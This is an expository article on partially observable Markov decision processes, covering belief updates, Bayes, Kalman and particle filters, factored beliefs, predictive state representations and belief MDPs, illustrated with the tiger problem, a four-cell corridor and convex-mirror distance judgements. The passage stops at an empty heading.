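# Partially observable Markov decision processes: acting on beliefs about a hidden state, and what a wrong observation model does to them

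## The model: states, actions and observations

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose state it cannot see. The agent receives signals that depend on the state only in part or by chance, and it chooses its actions based on what those signals make probable. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Researchers use POMDPs in operations research, robotics, artificial intelligence and psychology.

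A driver who wants to change lanes faces a problem of this kind. The driver must judge how far back the next car is, and how fast it is closing, from its image in a mirror. On the passenger side of an American car, that mirror may be convex, meaning that it bulges outward. This widens the view but makes other cars look smaller and therefore farther away. The US mirror rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, requires such mirrors to carry the words "Objects in Mirror Are Closer Than They Appear" and to have a radius of curvature between 889 and 1,651 mm (a smaller radius means a stronger curve).

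People misjudge distance in curved mirrors, at least when they are sitting still. In *Driver Perceptual Adaptation to Nonplanar Rearview Mirrors*, Flannagan, Sivak and Traube (1996) asked people to estimate the distance to a car behind them, and the curved mirrors led to substantial overestimates. The error shrank quickly once the experimenters began giving feedback, but it was still present after about an hour. In *A Field Study of Distance Perception with Large-Radius Convex Rearview Mirrors*, Flannagan, Sivak and colleagues found an 8% overestimate even with a nearly flat mirror, which had a radius of 8,900 mm.

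Morgan and Blanco (2010), in *Synthesis Study of Light Vehicle Non-Planar Mirror Research*, reviewed the literature for the US road safety agency and found mixed results once drivers were moving and could check their other mirrors too. Hecht and Brauer (2007), in *Convex rear view mirrors compromise distance and time-to-contact judgements*, could not reproduce the overestimate. They sat 29 people in front of a mirror on a gravel field and asked them to estimate the distance to wooden poles 10, 30 or 45 m behind them. The curve of the mirror made no significant difference to the average estimate, but it did make the estimates vary more.

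A signal can be noisy, and a person can also misread it in a consistent direction. The POMDP represents these two problems separately.

### When the agent can see the state

The model builds on a simpler one, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state. An MDP has a set of states S (the ways the world might be), a set of actions A, a transition model T and a reward function R. The transition model T(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s', given that the current state is s and the agent does a. The reward R(s,a) is a number that measures the immediate benefit of doing a in s.

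"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, so also knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the driver's state listed only the other car's position, the assumption would fail, because where the car goes next also depends on its speed. The assumption approximately holds if the state also includes speed.

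The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent then maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as the same reward now. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that this expected value is also the total reward, without discounting, that the agent should expect if the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

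In an MDP, an action may lead by chance to any of several states, but the agent always knows which state it has reached. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore only has to assign an action to each state.

### When the state is hidden

A policy that maps states to actions is useless to an agent that cannot identify its state. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, whose sensors sometimes report a corner when it is in a corridor. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it reacted only to its latest sensor reading, it would do the same thing in every place that produced the same reading. To do better, it has to remember its past actions and observations.

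A POMDP keeps the four parts of the MDP and its discount factor, and adds observations, a rule that connects them to the states, and a starting point. For the driver the parts might be these:

- The states S are the possible combinations of distance and speed of the car behind.
- The actions A are to change lanes, to stay put, or to look again.
- The transition model T(s'|s,a) gives the chances for the gap a second from now, given the gap now and what the driver does.
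- The reward R(s,a) is a small gain for getting into the other lane and an enormous loss for a collision.
- The observations, a set written Ω, are the images that might appear in the mirror.
- The observation model O(o|s',a) gives the probability of each image o, given the state s' that the world has just reached and the action a that led there.
- The discount factor γ fixes how much a later reward counts.
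- The initial belief b₀ gives each state a probability before the driver has looked at all.

Textbooks differ slightly in which items they include in the formal definition. Kaelbling and colleagues define the POMDP by the first six and introduce the other two as needed. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), include the initial probabilities in the definition, let the observation depend on the state alone, and sum rewards over a fixed number of steps without a discount. These choices don't affect what follows.

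In the technical sense used here, a belief state b is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and b(s) is the probability of state s under that distribution. The agent need not be able to put its belief into words.

One time step runs in this order:

1. The world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent has a belief b about it.
2. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of b.
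3. The action earns R(s,a), which depends on the real state whatever the agent believed.
4. The world moves to a new state s', with the probabilities in T(s'|s,a).
5. The agent receives an observation o, with the probabilities in O(o|s',a).
6. The agent combines b, a and o into a new belief b', and the next step begins.

The agent receives each observation after the state changes, so the observation depends on the new state s' rather than the previous state s. The observations don't include the reward by default. If the agent is meant to learn from its rewards, the modeller has to include them in the observation set Ω.

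The model also treats gathering information like any other action. Looking again in the mirror takes time and attention, and it affects what the driver will see. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a main attraction of the approach, because most actions both change the state and provide information. For example, a robot that drives into a wall has changed its position and learned that the corridor is a dead end.

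### Bayes' rule

Step 6 requires some probability theory because the observation model gives the probability of an observation given a state, while the agent needs the probability of a state given the observation. These two probabilities can differ greatly.

Suppose a driver glances into a flat mirror 100 times, and the car behind is close 30 times and far away 70 times. A far car always makes a small image. A close car usually makes a large one, but one time in five it makes a small one, perhaps because the car is small or the light is poor. The driver therefore sees 76 small images, 70 from far cars and 6 from close ones. Seeing a small image lowers the probability that the car is close from 30% to 6/76, or about 8%.

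Bayes' rule is this calculation in general form:

P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o)

P(s) is the probability of the state before the observation (0.3 for a close car), P(o|s) is the probability of the observation in that state (0.2), and P(o) is the overall probability of the observation (0.76). The result is 0.06/0.76, the same 8%. At every step in a POMDP, the agent first accounts for how its action may have changed the state, then repeats this calculation. The full formula appears later, with the belief update.

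### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, described here with the rules of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening carries a small penalty and is unreliable, because the agent sometimes hears the tiger behind the wrong door.

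The model has two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, and two observations, hearing the tiger on the left and hearing it on the right. The table gives the rest of the model.

| Action | Reward if tiger is left | Reward if tiger is right | Next state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Unchanged | True side with probability 0.85, wrong side with 0.15 |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Left or right, 0.5 each | Left or right, 0.5 each |
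| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Left or right, 0.5 each | Left or right, 0.5 each |

After the agent opens a door, it receives its reward or penalty, the tiger goes behind a door at random, and the game continues with both doors closed. The sound that follows is equally likely to come from either side, wherever the tiger is, so it carries no information. The agent's belief therefore returns to one half for each side, which is also the usual initial belief.

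Opening the tiger's door cancels the reward from ten correct doors, while the penalty for listening once is only a tenth of the reward from one correct door. The optimal policy therefore gathers several noisy signals before opening a door. Even this small example shows why hidden states are hard to handle. The signals can be wrong, each one reduces the agent's total reward, and the agent has to decide when it knows enough to act.

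### Where the model came from, and its two uses

Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist, set out the general framework in the mid-1960s. People usually cite his journal article, Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, but a technical paper for IBM's Nordic Laboratory, Åström (1964), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information*, preceded it. Operations researchers took up the problem in the 1970s. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with machine maintenance, where the controller sees a machine's output but not its internal condition. In the 1990s the model moved into artificial intelligence, and Kaelbling and colleagues wrote their paper partly to explain the operations research results to AI researchers.

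In all of this work, the model is a standard for judging decisions. The researcher writes down the states, probabilities and rewards, and asks what an agent ought to do. If a maintenance engineer does something else, that counts as the engineer's mistake and not as evidence against the model.

The model can also describe what a person or a machine does. The *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* published *A tutorial on partially observable Markov decision processes* in 2009. A model used this way has to fit behaviour, so if people act differently from its predictions, the model has to change. For example, in *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) wanted software that helps people with tasks such as steering a simulated lunar lander. They assumed that users act sensibly given their beliefs but that those beliefs may be wrong, and they looked for the errors in belief that would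 best explain each user's actions.

A description may also depart from the standard in how beliefs lead to actions. Reddy and colleagues give their model user a near-optimal rule for each known state, and average that rule over the states the user thinks possible. In the tiger problem, there would never be a reason to listen if the tiger's position were known, so a user following the averaged rule hardly ever listens and opens doors on a guess. This may be a harmless simplification for a lunar lander, but it would be a poor description of people who check before they act.

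### The true observation model and the assumed one

An agent needs an observation model to apply Bayes' rule, and that model may differ from the one that produces its observations. From here on, O(o|s',a) is the true observation model, which describes how the world and the agent's senses produce observations, and Ô(o|s',a) is the assumed observation model, which the agent uses to interpret them.

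If the mirror in the 100 glances is convex instead of flat, close cars look small more often, say three times in five. The driver will then see 88 small images, 70 from far cars and 18 from close ones, so a small image means a close car about 20% of the time. A driver who still reads the image as if the mirror were flat will put the chance at 8%, because the calculation is correct but uses the wrong Ô. The warning on the glass does not change the optics, and therefore does not change O, so if it works, it does so by changing Ô.

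The standard theory assumes that O and Ô are equal, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain why. Their agent values an action by averaging its reward over the belief, Σ b(s)R(s,a), where Σ means the sum over all states. They acknowledge that the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. But because the agent computes its beliefs from correct observation and transition models, they argue, its probabilities are the true ones and the average is the reward it should expect.

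Without that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a tiger agent thinks its hearing is right 95% of the time, but it is right only 85% of the time. The agent starts from even odds, listens once and hears the tiger on the left. It gives that side a probability of 0.95 and expects opening the right-hand door to earn 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5. It will actually earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average.

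A controller's designer can reasonably start by assuming that Ô matches the true observation model, because the designer supplies Ô and can improve it if it is wrong. Nobody designs a person's Ô, and an observer can only infer it from what the person does. In one version of Reddy and colleagues' method, the user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule but with observation probabilities that may differ from the true ones, and the software estimates those probabilities from the user's actions.

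The mirror experiments show how hard the inference can be. A consistent overestimate that shrinks with feedback suggests a wrong Ô that is moving towards O. Hecht and Brauer instead found greater scatter around an unchanged average, which could mean that O is noisier and people interpret it correctly. But they measured the scatter across different people, so it could equally come from drivers who each hold a different wrong Ô, some reading the image as too far and some as too near, so that the errors cancel in the average. Hecht and Brauer suspected that the curved mirror affected some participants more than others, perhaps because they lacked practice with one.

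## How the belief state is updated

After every action and observation, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b', using this formula:

b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(o|a,b)

Engineers call this computation the Bayes filter. It combines Bayes' rule, as in the example of the 100 glances, with the transition model.

### Deriving the formula

The new belief in state s' is the probability of s' given the old belief b, the action a and the observation o, written P(s'|o,a,b). Kaelbling and colleagues derive the update formula from this in a few lines, each using either a rule of probability or an assumption about the world.

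1. Bayes' rule turns P(s'|o,a,b) into P(o|s',a,b) P(s'|a,b) / P(o|a,b). This is always valid unless the denominator is zero.
2. P(o|s',a,b) becomes O(o|s',a). This assumes that the observation depends only on the new state and the action. A mirror that stays fogged for several glances breaks the assumption, because one blurred image then makes another more likely. The modeller can fix this by making the fog part of the state.
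3. P(s'|a,b) becomes Σ_s P(s'|s,a,b) P(s|a,b). This adds up the ways of arriving in s', one for each state the world might have been in before. It needs no assumption.
4. P(s'|s,a,b) becomes T(s'|s,a). This is the Markov assumption.
5. P(s|a,b) becomes b(s). This assumes that the choice of action carries no information about the state beyond what is already in the belief.

Line 5 makes an assumption that is easy to overlook. *Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter of lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, justifies it by noting that the agent chooses its action using only its own past observations and actions. The assumption would fail if a passenger who could see the other car told the driver when to pull out, because the instruction would be evidence that the lane was clear.

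In the formula, the sum Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s) is the prediction, or the belief after the action but before the observation. Multiplying by O(o|s',a) corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely.

The denominator P(o|a,b) is the sum of the numerators over all s'. It is the same for every state, so it only rescales the results to add up to 1. It is also the probability that the agent assigned, before looking, to the observation it then received. If these probabilities are consistently lower than the model predicts, the model is probably wrong.

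### A corridor with four cells

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four cells in a row, numbered from west to east, where cell 3 is the goal. The agent can see whether it is in the goal, but the other three cells look identical. The action EAST moves it one cell east with probability 0.9 and one cell west with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent knows only that it is not in the goal. It then chooses EAST twice without seeing the goal.

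| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after EAST | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after EAST again | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correction: no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the first prediction, the agent ends up in cell 1 if it started in cell 1 or 2 and the move failed, which has probability 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.067. It ends up in cell 2 if it started in cell 1 and the move worked (0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300). It ends up in the goal if it moved east from cell 2 or slipped west from cell 4 (0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.333). It ends up in cell 4 if it started there and pushed against the wall (0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300).

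The agent then sees no goal. That observation has probability 0 in cell 3 and 1 everywhere else, so the correction changes the probability of cell 3 from 0.333 to 0. The other three probabilities add up to 0.667, which is P(o|a,b), and dividing each by this sum gives 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. In the second round, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.55.

The belief in cell 4 has more than doubled, although the agent has seen only identical empty cells. If it had started in cell 2, it would probably have reached the goal on the first move, and if it had started in cell 1, on the second. Missing the goal twice is therefore evidence that it started in cell 4 and has been pushing against the wall.

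### The tiger in log-odds

When there are only two states, the agent can track the ratio of their probabilities. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction leaves the belief unchanged. Dividing the formula for "left" by the formula for "right" cancels the denominator:

b'(left) / b'(right) = [O(o|left) / O(o|right)] × [b(left) / b(right)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds ln(b(left)/b(right)) start at 0 (even odds). The agent adds ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 each time it hears the tiger on the left and subtracts 1.73 each time it hears the tiger on the right.

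| Sounds from the left minus sounds from the right | Log-odds | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 0.995 |

The order of the sounds makes no difference, so the agent only needs to remember the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. In the best plan that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for an agent starting from even odds, the agent listens until one side is ahead by two. When they lowered the reliability of hearing to 0.65, each sound changed the log-odds by only ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, and the agent needed a lead of five.

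This count works because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Suppose the tiger swaps sides with probability 0.1 before each sound. After hearing it once on the left, the agent assigns probability 0.85 to that side. The prediction step lowers this to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and a second sound from the left then raises it to 0.95 instead of 0.97. Older sounds now count for less than recent ones, so the order of the sounds affects the belief.

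### Wrong starting beliefs and impossible observations

Log-odds also show the effect of a bad starting belief. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, when it has no reason to favour either side. Its log-odds are too high by ln 9 = 2.20, slightly more than the change produced by one sound. In the standard tiger problem, this error stays the same size until the agent opens a door, but it affects the belief less and less as the agent keeps listening and evidence for the true side accumulates.

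No number of sounds will change a starting belief of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. In the formula, the correction multiplies the zero probability, which leaves it at zero. Only the prediction can make a state with probability zero possible again, if the world can move into it from a state the agent considers possible.

The formula also fails when the agent makes an observation that it had given zero probability. Suppose the agent in the corridor is certain that it is in cell 1, goes EAST and sees the goal. It could only have reached cell 1 or cell 2, and its model rules out seeing the goal from either, so P(o|a,b) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The agent can tell that its belief or its model was wrong, but Bayes' rule doesn't provide a new belief. Designers usually either prevent this by giving every possibility at least a small probability or have the agent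 restart from a broad belief.

Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review research on when an agent recovers from a wrong starting belief, which control theorists call filter stability. Their definitions require the wrong belief to give nonzero probability to everything that has nonzero probability under the right belief. In one result they review, if (1 − m)(2 − q) is below 1, the average gap between the two beliefs shrinks at every step to at most that fraction of its previous size.

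Here m is the mixing rate of the transitions. The overlap between two states is found by taking the smaller of their two probabilities of leading to each next state and adding these up, and m is the smallest overlap for any pair of states. The number q is the same quantity for the observations. If the agent only listens and the tiger swaps sides with probability 0.3, m is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and q is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The factor is then 0.68, so the gap shrinks by about a third at each step.

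For the standard tiger problem, m is 0 while the agent listens and the factor is 1.7, so the result does not guarantee recovery. The sounds still eventually correct the mistake, as we saw from the log-odds, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for recovery.

### Why the belief is enough

The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything relevant to predicting the future or choosing well. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Åström.

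Suppose two different histories have led the agent to the same belief b. The proof shows, by induction on the number of steps left, that the agent can expect the same reward from then on in both cases, so it gains nothing by remembering which history it had.

- With one step left, action a has an expected reward of Σ_s b(s)R(s,a). This depends on the history only through b, and so does the best reward the agent can get, V₁(b).
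- Now suppose that this is true with k − 1 steps left, so that the best expected total is V_{k−1}(b). With k steps left, action a first earns Σ_s b(s)R(s,a) on average. The agent then receives observation o with probability P(o|a,b) and moves to the belief b'. Both of these come from b, a and o alone. The best expected total is therefore V_k(b) = max_a [Σ_s b(s)R(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|a,b) V_{k−1}(b')], and the history appears nowhere in it.
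- If the process never ends, the discounted rewards after step k add up to at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. This shrinks to nothing as k grows, so the result still holds.

The agent can also use its current belief to compute the probability of any series of future observations, which is the product of the denominators of the successive belief updates.

According to Hauskrecht, a summary can replace the full history only if it gives the same probabilities for the current state and for the next observation after each action. He also mentions models in which a belief about the current state is not enough, such as those where observations arrive late or actions take effect after a delay. If the tiger's growl reached the agent one step late, a growl heard just after the agent opened a door would be about the tiger's old position. The agent would need a belief about the previous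 state as well as the current one.

The most probable state alone is not a sufficient statistic. If the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 or 0.97, the most probable state is "left" in both cases, but opening the right-hand door earns −6.5 on average at 0.85 and +6.7 at 0.97. An agent that remembers only "left" therefore cannot tell whether to open that door. It also cannot update its belief correctly, because hearing the tiger on the right should lower a belief of 0.85 to 0.50 and a belief of 0.97 to 0.85. In the corridor, no single state is most probable after the first move, because cells 2 and 4, on either side of the goal, are equally likely.

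The belief can be sufficient without being small. In the corridor, it stays at four numbers however long the agent walks, while the history keeps growing. When the state is a continuous quantity such as distance, the belief is a curve, and *Problems with Partial Information* points out that storing it can take more memory than the history it replaces.

The proof also assumes that the agent has the right T and O. A commenter on *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the agent couldn't get them from its observations as the essay described them. The author agreed and replied that the designer builds them in. For example, designers can build Martian gravity into a Mars rover's software and make the wind speed at the landing site, which they don't know, part of the hidden state for the rover to estimate. They can do this for anything they know they don't know,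 but it doesn't help with an Ô that they wrongly believe to be correct.

### A continuous state: the Kalman filter

For a continuous state, the sums in the formula become integrals, which are usually hard to compute. They are easy to compute if the belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the state changes linearly and all the noise is normal. The belief then stays normal, so the agent only has to track its mean and variance. This method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

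Let x be the difference, in metres, between the true distance of the car behind and 30 m. The driver's belief about x has mean 0 and variance 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 m. A sensor with a noise variance of 1 then gives a reading of 5. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves:

exp(−x²/8) × exp(−(5 − x)²/2) = constant × exp(−(x − 4)²/1.6)

The result is another bell curve. The usual shortcut for finding its mean and variance is to compute the gain, which is the old variance divided by the sum of the old variance and the noise variance, here 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The mean moves that fraction of the way from the old mean to the reading, so it becomes 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. The variance becomes (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The new mean is closer to the reading than to the old mean because the sensor was more precise than the driver's belief.

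The prediction step adds uncertainty. If the gap drifts at random with a variance of 3.2 before the next reading, the variance of the driver's belief goes back up to 0.8 + 3.2 = 4, and the gain is 0.8 again. A reading of 6 would then move the mean from 4 to 5.6.

The new variance doesn't depend on the reading. If the sensor had read 50 instead of 5, the mean would have moved to 40 and the variance would still be 0.8, even though 50 is 22 standard deviations from what the driver expected. A person would suspect a broken sensor, but the model doesn't allow for one. A single bell curve also wouldn't suit the office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues, because the curve's centre would fall somewhere between the fourth floor and the seventh.

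### Particle filters

To update its belief exactly, the agent has to consider every pair of old and new states. If the state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion states and more than a billion billion pairs, so the agent has to approximate.

A particle filter represents the belief by a collection of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one complete possible state, and the share of particles in a state stands for its probability. One update goes like this:

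1. Start with N particles drawn at random from the current belief.
2. For each particle, draw a next state at random from T(s'|s,a). This is the prediction.
3. Give each particle a weight of O(o|s',a), the probability of the actual observation in that particle's new state. This is the correction.
4. Divide the weights by their sum. The weighted particles are now the new belief.
5. Draw N new particles from these, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Unlikely guesses tend to disappear and likely ones to multiply.

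With 300 particles in the corridor, the agent starts with about 100 in each of the three ordinary cells. After EAST, there are on average 20 in cell 1, 90 in cell 2, 100 in cell 3 (the goal) and 90 in cell 4. The agent doesn't see the goal, so the 100 particles in cell 3 get weight 0. Of the remaining 200, 10% are in cell 1 and 45% in each of cells 2 and 4, which matches the exact answer. A real run would differ a little because the draws are random.

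The resampling in step 5 can cause a failure called particle depletion. Suppose an agent tracks the tiger with 20 particles and hears it on the left three times. The exact probability of "right" is now about 0.005, or a tenth of a particle, so in most runs no particles will remain on the right. The tiger doesn't move while the agent listens, so step 2 will never put one back. If the agent then hears the tiger on the right five times in a row, its belief should swing to 97% for the right, but the particle filter will still be at 100% for the left.

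Using more particles makes this rarer. Many programs also resample only when the weights have become very uneven, or move a few particles at random. But tracking a state with many variables can require an impractical number of particles, because few of them will be close to the true state.

The same shortage can make an observation seem impossible. If no particle is in a state that could produce the observation, all the weights are zero and the program cannot do the division in step 4. This can happen by chance even when the observation is reasonably likely under the exact belief.

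### Factored beliefs

Another approach is to split the state into parts and keep a separate belief about each one. For 30 yes-or-no facts, this takes 30 numbers instead of about a billion. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, worked out how much accuracy this loses.

Boyen and Koller show that the parts of the state can all become correlated within a few steps, even if they start out independent and each affects only one or two others. To keep these correlations from building up, their method discards them after each ordinary update. It does this by computing the belief about each part separately and multiplying these beliefs together.

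Suppose two cars behind the driver will either both brake or both keep going, with equal chances. A factored belief gives each car a separate 50% chance of braking. Multiplying these gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including the two that cannot happen. If the driver then sees one car brake, the exact belief gives the other a 100% chance of braking, while the factored belief still gives it 50%.

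Boyen and Koller proved that such errors don't accumulate over time, provided the world is random enough. They measured error by the KL divergence from the exact belief p to the approximate belief p̂, which is Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/p̂(s)). In the example of the two cars, this divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

When the agent puts both beliefs through the same transition model, the divergence between them shrinks to at most 1 − m times its previous size, where m is the mixing rate, because the random transitions remove some of the difference. Correcting both with the same observation doesn't increase the divergence on average. If discarding the correlations adds an error of at most ε at each step, the total expected error is at most ε + (1 − m)ε + (1 − m)²ε + …, which never exceeds ε/m. For a tiger that swaps sides with probability 0.1, m is 0.2 and the limit is 5ε.

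They tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables, which they divided into two loosely connected groups of five. An update took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 for the exact update. The average error was 0.0007, with occasional spikes up to 0.065, and did not appear to grow over the run. On a model of a water treatment plant, the method was 31 times faster than the exact update and had an average error of 0.006.

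The error depended heavily on the choice of groups. Over eight runs of the traffic model, the average error was 0.0006 with the two groups of five. Splitting them into four smaller groups raised it to 0.015, and using three groups that did not follow the model's structure gave 0.13, about 200 times the error of the best division.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. For the two groups of five, Boyen and Koller calculated a lower bound on the mixing rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the theorem only limits the total error to 25 million times the error of one step. This limit applies to the average error, so a run of very unlikely observations can temporarily push the actual error much higher. If nothing in the world changes at random, as when the agent listens in the standard tiger problem, the mixing rate m is zero and the theorem gives no limit.

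If old information becomes less useful over time, the agent can also ignore it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines an approximate belief that starts from a fixed distribution and uses only the last L actions and observations. This suits a tiger that keeps changing sides. With the standard tiger and L = 1, however, the agent's belief would never get above 0.85, no matter how long it listened.

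### Doing without hidden states

A predictive state representation (PSR) replaces the hidden states with predictions of things the agent can observe. Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed the idea in 2001, and *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) gave it a more general theory.

The basic unit is a test, a series of actions and observations such as "listen and hear left, then listen and hear left again". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The agent keeps the predictions for a small set of core tests, which the modeller chooses so that the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the core predictions.

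In the tiger problem, the tests "listen and hear left" and "listen and hear right" are enough to represent the state. Each has probability 0.5 at the start. To update, the agent divides the probability of a longer test by the probability of the part that has already happened. Hearing left twice in a row has probability 0.3725 at the start, so after one sound from the left, the chance that the next will also be from the left is 0.3725/0.5 = 0.745. An agent with a belief of 0.85 gets the same answer from 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, but the predictive state representation (PSR) calculation doesn't use the tiger's location, and someone could estimate both of its numbers by counting sounds.

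A POMDP with k states never needs more than k core tests. Singh and colleagues also show that a PSR can model some systems with a small set of core tests where a POMDP would need infinitely many hidden states. This is possible because the weights in a PSR, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP, can be negative.

Singh and colleagues expected PSRs to be easier to learn from data because everything in them is observable. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) divides learning a PSR into finding a set of core tests, known as the discovery problem, and then estimating their weights.

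A PSR can also leave out information the agent needs. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) writes the predictive state as the belief multiplied by a matrix of test probabilities, and this multiplication can lose information. Suppose the tiger agent is equally likely to hear the tiger on the left or the right, wherever the tiger is, but someone has told it that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.9. Both states lead to the same predictions about sounds, so the PSR cannot record the tip, even though the tip shows which door to open. If the agent also observes its rewards, "open the left door and receive +10" becomes a test. Its probability depends on where the tiger is, so the PSR can record the tip.

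## From beliefs to actions

An agent with a correct belief still needs a rule for choosing actions. The usual way to find one is to treat the belief itself as the state. The agent can't see where the tiger is, but it always knows its own belief, so the POMDP turns into an ordinary MDP with a different set of states. Researchers call this the belief MDP. It has these parts:

- The states are all the possible beliefs. In the tiger problem, a belief is a single number p between 0 and 1, the probability that the tiger is on the left.
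- The actions are the same as before.
- If the agent does a at belief b, it moves to the updated belief b' with probability P(o|a,b), for each observation o. (If two observations lead to the same belief, their probabilities add up.)
- The reward for doing a at belief b is the average Σ b(s)R(s,a).

At p = 0.85, for example, listening moves the belief to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.50 with probability 0.255. Opening either door moves it to 0.50 for certain. The average belief after listening is 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.85, the same as before. Evidence can change a belief a lot, but if the agent's model is right, the average change is zero.

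The best expected total reward from belief b, written V*(b), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s)R(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|a,b) V*(b') ]

This is the formula from the proof that the belief is enough, but without the number of remaining steps and with V* on both sides. For γ below 1, only one function satisfies it. The optimal policy takes whichever action gives the maximum. Value iteration approaches V* by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so a program can't go through them one at a time.

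### Plans as straight lines

Suppose the tiger agent has one action left and believes with probability p that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. Opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 on average, which is −45 at even odds. Listening always earns −1, so opening the right-hand door is better only if p is above 0.90. By symmetry, the agent should open the left-hand door only if p is below 0.10. After a single sound, p is 0.85 or 0.15, so the agent should listen again, even though it has no later action in which to use what it hears.

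With more steps left, the agent chooses a plan that also covers what to do after each possible observation. Such a plan is called a policy tree, and it has a first action, a branch for each observation, another action at the end of each branch, and so on. One two-step plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left and listen again otherwise. On average, this plan earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85 if it is on the right. At belief p, the plan's value is 7.35p − 16.85(1 − p), which is a straight line in p.

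There are 27 two-step plans. With no discounting, these five are enough to give the best value at every belief:

| Plan | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open left whatever the sound | −101 | 9 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Listen, then open left if the sound is from the right, else listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
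| Listen, then open right if the sound is from the left, else listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open right whatever the sound | 9 | −101 | 0.98 to 1 |

The optimal value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. Taking the highest of several straight lines gives a graph of straight pieces that bends only upwards, so the value function is piecewise linear and convex. Smallwood and Sondik proved this for every POMDP with a finite number of steps left in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. For any number of hidden states, each plan has a list of values, one per state, called an alpha vector. With three hidden states, the lines become planes and the value function looks like a bowl.

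A program can therefore handle the infinitely many beliefs by storing only the lines that are highest for at least one belief. There are usually far fewer such lines than plans. The tiger agent has 14,348,907 four-step plans, and Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five of them.

### Why the tiger agent waits

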